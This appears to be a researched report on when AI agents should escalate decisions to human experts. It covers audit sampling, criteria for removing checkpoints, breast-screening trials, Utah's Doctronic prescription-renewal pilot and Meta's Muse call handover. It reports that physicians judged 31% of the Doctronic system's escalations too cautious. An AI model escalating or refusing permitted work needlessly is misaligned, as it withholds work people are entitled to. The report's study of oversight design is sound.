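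Lykouris and Weng argue against setting aside a fixed part of reviewers' time for labelling, because that time is wasted when posts surge. Their system instead prioritises a post when the classification of its type is still uncertain, and allows only one such post in the queue at a time. This is a better use of reviewers' time for learning about a new type. But their model assumes that the harmfulness of each type stays the same, so it gives no reason to recheck a type whose classification already seems settled, whereas a random audit does recheck it.

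### When the model or the cases change

When the agent is updated, its old success rates become unreliable. The right answers for old contracts stay the same, so the company can test the new version on contracts that lawyers have already judged before letting it decide anything.

Those contracts are not a fair sample, so the company has to weight them. After ten weeks it has 3,000 escalated contracts and 350 audited ones. Since the lawyers audited one in 20 unanimous contracts, each audited contract stands for 20. If the new version is right on 2,400 of the escalated contracts and 336 of the audited ones, an unweighted count gives 81.7% accuracy. The weighted figure is (2,400 + 336 × 20) / 10,000, or 91.2%.

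Stored cases are especially useful if the agent changes often. McKinsey writes that companies often need to adjust working agents every couple of days, and 35 audits a week can't establish a new success rate that quickly. The company could group small changes into one release and raise the audit rate after each release. After a large change, it could also let lawyers decide more types of contract until it has enough new results.

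A different mix of contracts can lower overall accuracy even if the agent hasn't changed. If settlements double, the company can estimate the new overall accuracy by weighting its existing success rate for each type by that type's new share. A new type has no success rate yet, so lawyers should decide those contracts at first. The company can also track how often all five runs agree, which, as Saketos and colleagues point out, needs no labels. If agreement jumps from 70% to 85% after an update, the company has good reason to audit more contracts that week, because the agent may have become more accurate or may only be repeating itself more.

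### Changing or removing a checkpoint

Many companies would look first at how often experts overrule the agent. A practitioner writing for the consultancy Thoughtworks proposes choosing a maximum override rate and a number of runs in advance, then removing the checkpoint if the rate stays below the maximum for that many runs. Checkpoints on irreversible decisions would stay regardless. The proposal comes from the writer's experience, not a study, but fixing the test in advance prevents a company from stopping the count when the result suits it.

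The company can use the contract costs to set a maximum error rate. A review costs a tenth as much as an error, so reviews are worthwhile only if they correct the agent at least 10% of the time. If lawyers read 29 contracts in a row without finding an error, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's true error rate is below 10%, provided that the lawyers would have noticed any errors. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the maximum is 2% and the company needs 149 contracts in a row without an error.

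That proviso is why a low override rate is ambiguous. Suppose lawyers overrule the agent on 4% of the contracts at a checkpoint, always correctly. The agent may be wrong on 4% of the contracts, with the lawyers catching every error, or on 20%, with the lawyers catching one error in five. In both cases, a €40 review prevents an average loss of only €16. In the first case the company should stop the reviews, but in the second it should improve them, because a careful review would prevent an average loss of up to €80. The company can distinguish the two cases by planting errors in some contracts and checking how many the lawyers catch.

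| Finding | Change to the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Audits find a type of case on which the agent is less accurate than the threshold requires | Tighten it by escalating that type |
| The agent has changed, or a new type of case has few labels | Tighten it until enough results exist |
| Experts catch planted errors but rarely find real ones | Loosen it by reviewing a sample |
| Experts miss planted errors | Keep it and improve the review |
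| Delay costs more than the reviews save | Loosen it while the queue is long, starting with the least valuable reviews |
| A law requires the review, or the action is irreversible and serious | Keep it, whatever the override rate |

The Business Times article, which uses a bank as its example, adds that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. In that case, the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

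Thoughtworks also recommends recording a one-line reason for every decision at a checkpoint. When the same reason keeps coming up, it becomes a written instruction for the agent, and someone reruns the old case to check whether the instruction works. For example, if the contract lawyers keep rejecting renewals because the notice period is too short, an instruction can give the agent the minimum period, and fewer renewals will need a lawyer.

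If the company removes a checkpoint, it stops getting labels for that type of case, so it would not notice if removing it was a mistake. It is safer to reduce the reviews in stages, from all renewals to a quarter and then to the 5% that the audit covers.

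## Escalation to experts in working systems

If a company reduces expert reviews in stages, someone has to find out what happens to the cases that experts no longer review. Breast cancer screening has the best evidence on this, because researchers can follow the women afterwards and count the cancers that screening missed. Much less is known about a state programme for renewing prescriptions or an agent that makes phone calls.

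### A second radiologist for high-risk mammograms

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Most images show no sign of cancer, and radiologists are scarce, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out.

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme, tested whether software could choose the images that need a second reader. The software gives each image a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. The software never cleared a woman on its own, so escalation in this trial meant adding a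 second expert.

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If every image would otherwise have had exactly two readings, a second radiologist must have read about 12% of the images: 88 images with one reading and 12 with two make 112 readings instead of 200. (Conferences about difficult images would change this estimate slightly.)

The trial's first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found cancer in 6.1 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, a difference just short of statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other for more tests, and the rate of false alarms was 1.5% in both. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later results, in which detection was 29% higher in the AI group, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0, with no significant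 rise in false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. If the extra detections included cancers that would soon have caused symptoms, interval cancers should become rarer. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but this could be due to chance. The researchers designed the comparison to rule out a marked increase, not to prove a fall. Ruling out such an increase is a strong result for a workflow that removes almost half of the expert readings.

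Radiologists in the trial found more cancers with fewer readings, but the software also gave them decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, so even a radiologist who read an image alone had help. Because the trial tested this support together with the rule for choosing cases, their effects can't be separated. A company that copies only the rule might save review time without catching any more errors.

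MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions* compared that version with a newer one on past mammograms. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among those that screening had detected, but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the images from women with interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader, although some of those cancers may not have been visible yet. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would see a clear improvement and would not learn that the software was no better at flagging the cancers they had missed.

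Germany's PRAIM study was larger than the first MASAI analysis but wasn't randomised. It covered 463,094 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each image, with AI support for 260,739 of the women. The software gives no prediction for images on which its confidence is low, much like Chow's machines, which could decline to give an answer.

Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. That was 17.6% more than radiologists without it, which implies a rate of about 5.7 in the comparison group. The radiologists with AI support also called back a smaller share of women. These results come from ordinary clinical work, but the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affect detection. Because two readers still assessed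 every image in PRAIM, the study can't show whether it is safe to remove one.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each image without seeing the software's result. If the software's risk score passed a preset limit, the image went to the radiologists' conference even when both had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader* reports that this did better than the usual double reading. The design adds cases to the conference and still needs two radiologists to read every image, but it has an advantage where automation bias is a concern, because the software can't influence their first opinions.

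None of this software is an agent. It scores a complete image without using tools, so it can't misread an instruction or guess a missing fact halfway through a task. The trial's design is therefore more applicable to agents than its numbers are. The contract company could randomly split its contracts into two halves, use its trigger to select which ones a lawyer reads in the first half, and have lawyers read everything in the second. It could later compare the errors in both. It would need to look for errors in the contracts no lawyer had read, as the Swedish researchers did when they counted interval cancers.

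### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic recommends whether to renew prescriptions that a clinician wrote. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

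Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The list of permitted drugs is still broad and includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners such as apixaban.

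A request works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

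The system escalates a case automatically when the answers conflict, the patient may have a complication from the drug, Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose, or the case is too complex, which the agreement doesn't define. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can also send a renewal to a physician, and the software must notify them that the renewal came from an AI system. The pharmacist is a useful additional check because the physicians who receive these cases hold Utah licences but work with Doctronic.

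The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every decision before it takes effect. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. In the last phase, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a faster reduction, with review falling to a 10% sample in the second phase. The state would then enter the last phase with about 100 checked patients from the second phase instead of 1,000.

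### What the Utah results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. The table converts these percentages into cases.

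| AI's decision, per 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 |

The AI escalated about three-quarters of the requests that a physician thought needed further review. If the AI had worked alone, then in about six of every 100 requests it would have sent the renewal to a pharmacy before the physician was ready to approve it.

Doctronic also has a more favourable figure. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. A second physician looked at the cases where the first wanted more information, but seems not to have looked at the others, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have objected to some. They sided with the AI on about two-thirds of the first physicians' objections,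 so Doctronic's physicians evidently disagree about when a patient needs a test.

Slides from the State of Utah report that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is less reassuring than it would be if the physicians had decided without seeing the AI's recommendation. They were reviewing its work and could judge only the information it had gathered, as in the tests of guardrailed AMIE. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal facts that the AI had missed. The slides list stricter requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

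All these figures come from Doctronic's physicians, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. When the state published the figures, it had begun an independent review but had no results yet. In the agreement, Doctronic also claims that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. That number comes from a study that Doctronic's two founders took part in, which covered 500 urgent-care consultations. The study tested a different task, and the leading diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases.

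There is even less evidence about harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where its system and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office believes the safeguards protect typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits.

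Such reports can easily miss harm. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who bleeds because of a drug interaction may go to a hospital that never contacts the company. Even if researchers followed all 1,250 patients in the first two phases and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. An interim record without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe without a physician, especially for drugs such as blood thinners.

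The pilot hasn't yet saved physicians any reviews. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reported in October 2026 that a physician still approved every recommended renewal. In the last phase, physicians would see about a third of all requests: the 28% that the AI escalates, plus 5% to 10% of the renewals. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more drugs after studying the overcautious escalations. That would further reduce the workload, but it could also let through more of the renewals that physicians wouldn't yet approve. The Utah office has been more patient, writing that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

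Doctors' organisations want stronger evidence first. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the programme to be suspended. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The state kept the pilot running and later formed a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

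The agreement also makes physicians less accountable for renewals. Utah has promised not to discipline physicians merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, though Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for such injuries. The waiver does little harm while physicians read every case, but once renewals go out without prior review, the prescription will carry the name of someone who may never have seen it.

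Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots of this kind, which Utah announced in October while its first was still in its opening phase. One plans exercises for pelvic floor problems, one renews prescriptions, and one can prescribe certain acne drugs for the first time. Licensed clinicians oversee all three in phases.

### Human callers for Meta's Muse

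Meta's agent Muse can phone US businesses for its users, for instance to book a haircut, check whether a shop has an item or collect quotes from builders. According to internal posts reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), Meta told employees in September 2026 that Muse could now also hand a call to a trained person at a call centre. That person would place the call and complete the request, and the user would then get a transcript and a summary.

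Reuters also saw internal posts, and The Business Times published the Reuters report as *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta had switched on the human concierge for half of its employees, who could opt out. One reason for the feature was that some businesses hung up when they heard an AI voice. An employee who had tried to reach his insurer wrote that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI".

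The callers aren't experts in the sense used here, and don't need to be. Muse may have every detail needed to book a haircut and still fail because the hairdresser won't talk to a machine. Almost any polite caller can solve that problem as well as a lawyer or doctor could. By contrast, having a call-centre worker read out the contract agent's question about liability would not help answer it. Before paying for an expert, a company should check whether the agent lacks knowledge or only needs someone whom others are willing to deal with.

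A vice-president at Meta wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. She didn't give that lower percentage, so readers can't tell from the posts how much the callers helped. It is also unknown how many calls Meta tested and what counted as a success. If people handled mostly simple bookings, for example, their success rate would be higher than it would be across all requests. Koebler could not establish what made Muse pass a call to a person, or how often it did so.

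The handover also created problems. Some testers learned only after the call that a person had made it, and one worried about information they had shared thinking only the AI would use it. Meta had advertised Muse's secure, separate storage for each user, but employees warned that a single bug could expose unnecessary details to the callers. When Meta replied that the callers had received a lot of training to keep data safe, an employee objected that training isn't a security mechanism. Another employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, found in the transcript that the human caller had made a racist reference.

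The vice-president called starting the test without proper disclosure "a miss" and wrote that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A company spokesperson described employees' response as "overwhelmingly positive" and promised that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) reports that paying subscribers could use Muse's calling feature by 12 November.

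Escalation to experts raises the same privacy problem, often in a more serious form, because the cases contain medical or commercial secrets. Before the user types anything sensitive, the software should tell them that a person may see the request. It should pass on only what that person needs. A caller booking a haircut needs only a name and a time, but an expert usually needs much more, including the full documents, so limiting the data can't replace telling the user.

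### Buying an expert's answer

Companies without their own experts can use services such as Toloka's Tendem, which let agents call on paid specialists. The contract company would learn little about such a service from the vendor's average success rate, which depends on the tasks the vendor chose and on who graded them.

Suppose, in the invented workflow, that a service charges €15 per contract and its specialists are right 85% of the time, while the company's lawyer costs €40 per contract and is right 95% of the time. An error costs €400. Including errors, the average cost per contract is €75 with the service (€15 plus €60) and €60 with the lawyer (€40 plus €20). On a contract where four of the agent's five runs agree, the service would save only €5 and the lawyer would save €20, even though the service charges less than half as much.

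The company can test the service on old contracts, as it does with its own lawyers. It should also ask who the specialists are and whether they hold the licence that the decision requires. Specialists who are paid per answer may consult a language model themselves, in which case the company pays for a second opinion that can share the agent's errors. The test contracts will reveal this only if they include mistakes that models commonly make.

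### Which designs have outcome data

| System | Who takes over | What triggers it | Share escalated | Evidence on errors | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | A second radiologist joins the first | A risk score of 10 | About 12%, calculated from the workload | Randomised trial: 29% more cancers detected, interval cancers no more common | 44% less reading |
| PRAIM | Nobody: two radiologists read every image | None | None | Observational: 17.6% more cancers detected with AI support | Still two readers per image |
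| Doctronic in Utah | A physician who works with the company | Conflicting answers, complexity, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | 28%, though physicians review every case so far | Agreement with the company's physicians, no comparison group | No reviews saved so far |
| Meta's Muse | A call-centre worker | Not public | Not public | 95% to 98% success in some internal tests, no figure for AI calls | Not public |

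Only the two screening studies compare outcomes with and without AI, and only MASAI tests whether experts can safely skip some of the work. Both studies involve cases unlike those agents usually handle. The Utah programme is much closer to an agent that asks questions and decides when to escalate, but its results measure agreement between the system and its human reviewers.

Utah could still collect outcome data before it allows renewals without prior review. It could randomly assign requests to the AI or to a physician who takes the history herself, then follow both groups of patients through their health records. Detecting a difference in rare injuries would take far more than 1,250 patients. But a trial of that size could show whether the AI misses drug interactions or overdue laboratory tests more often than physicians do, and these omissions usually come before an injury.
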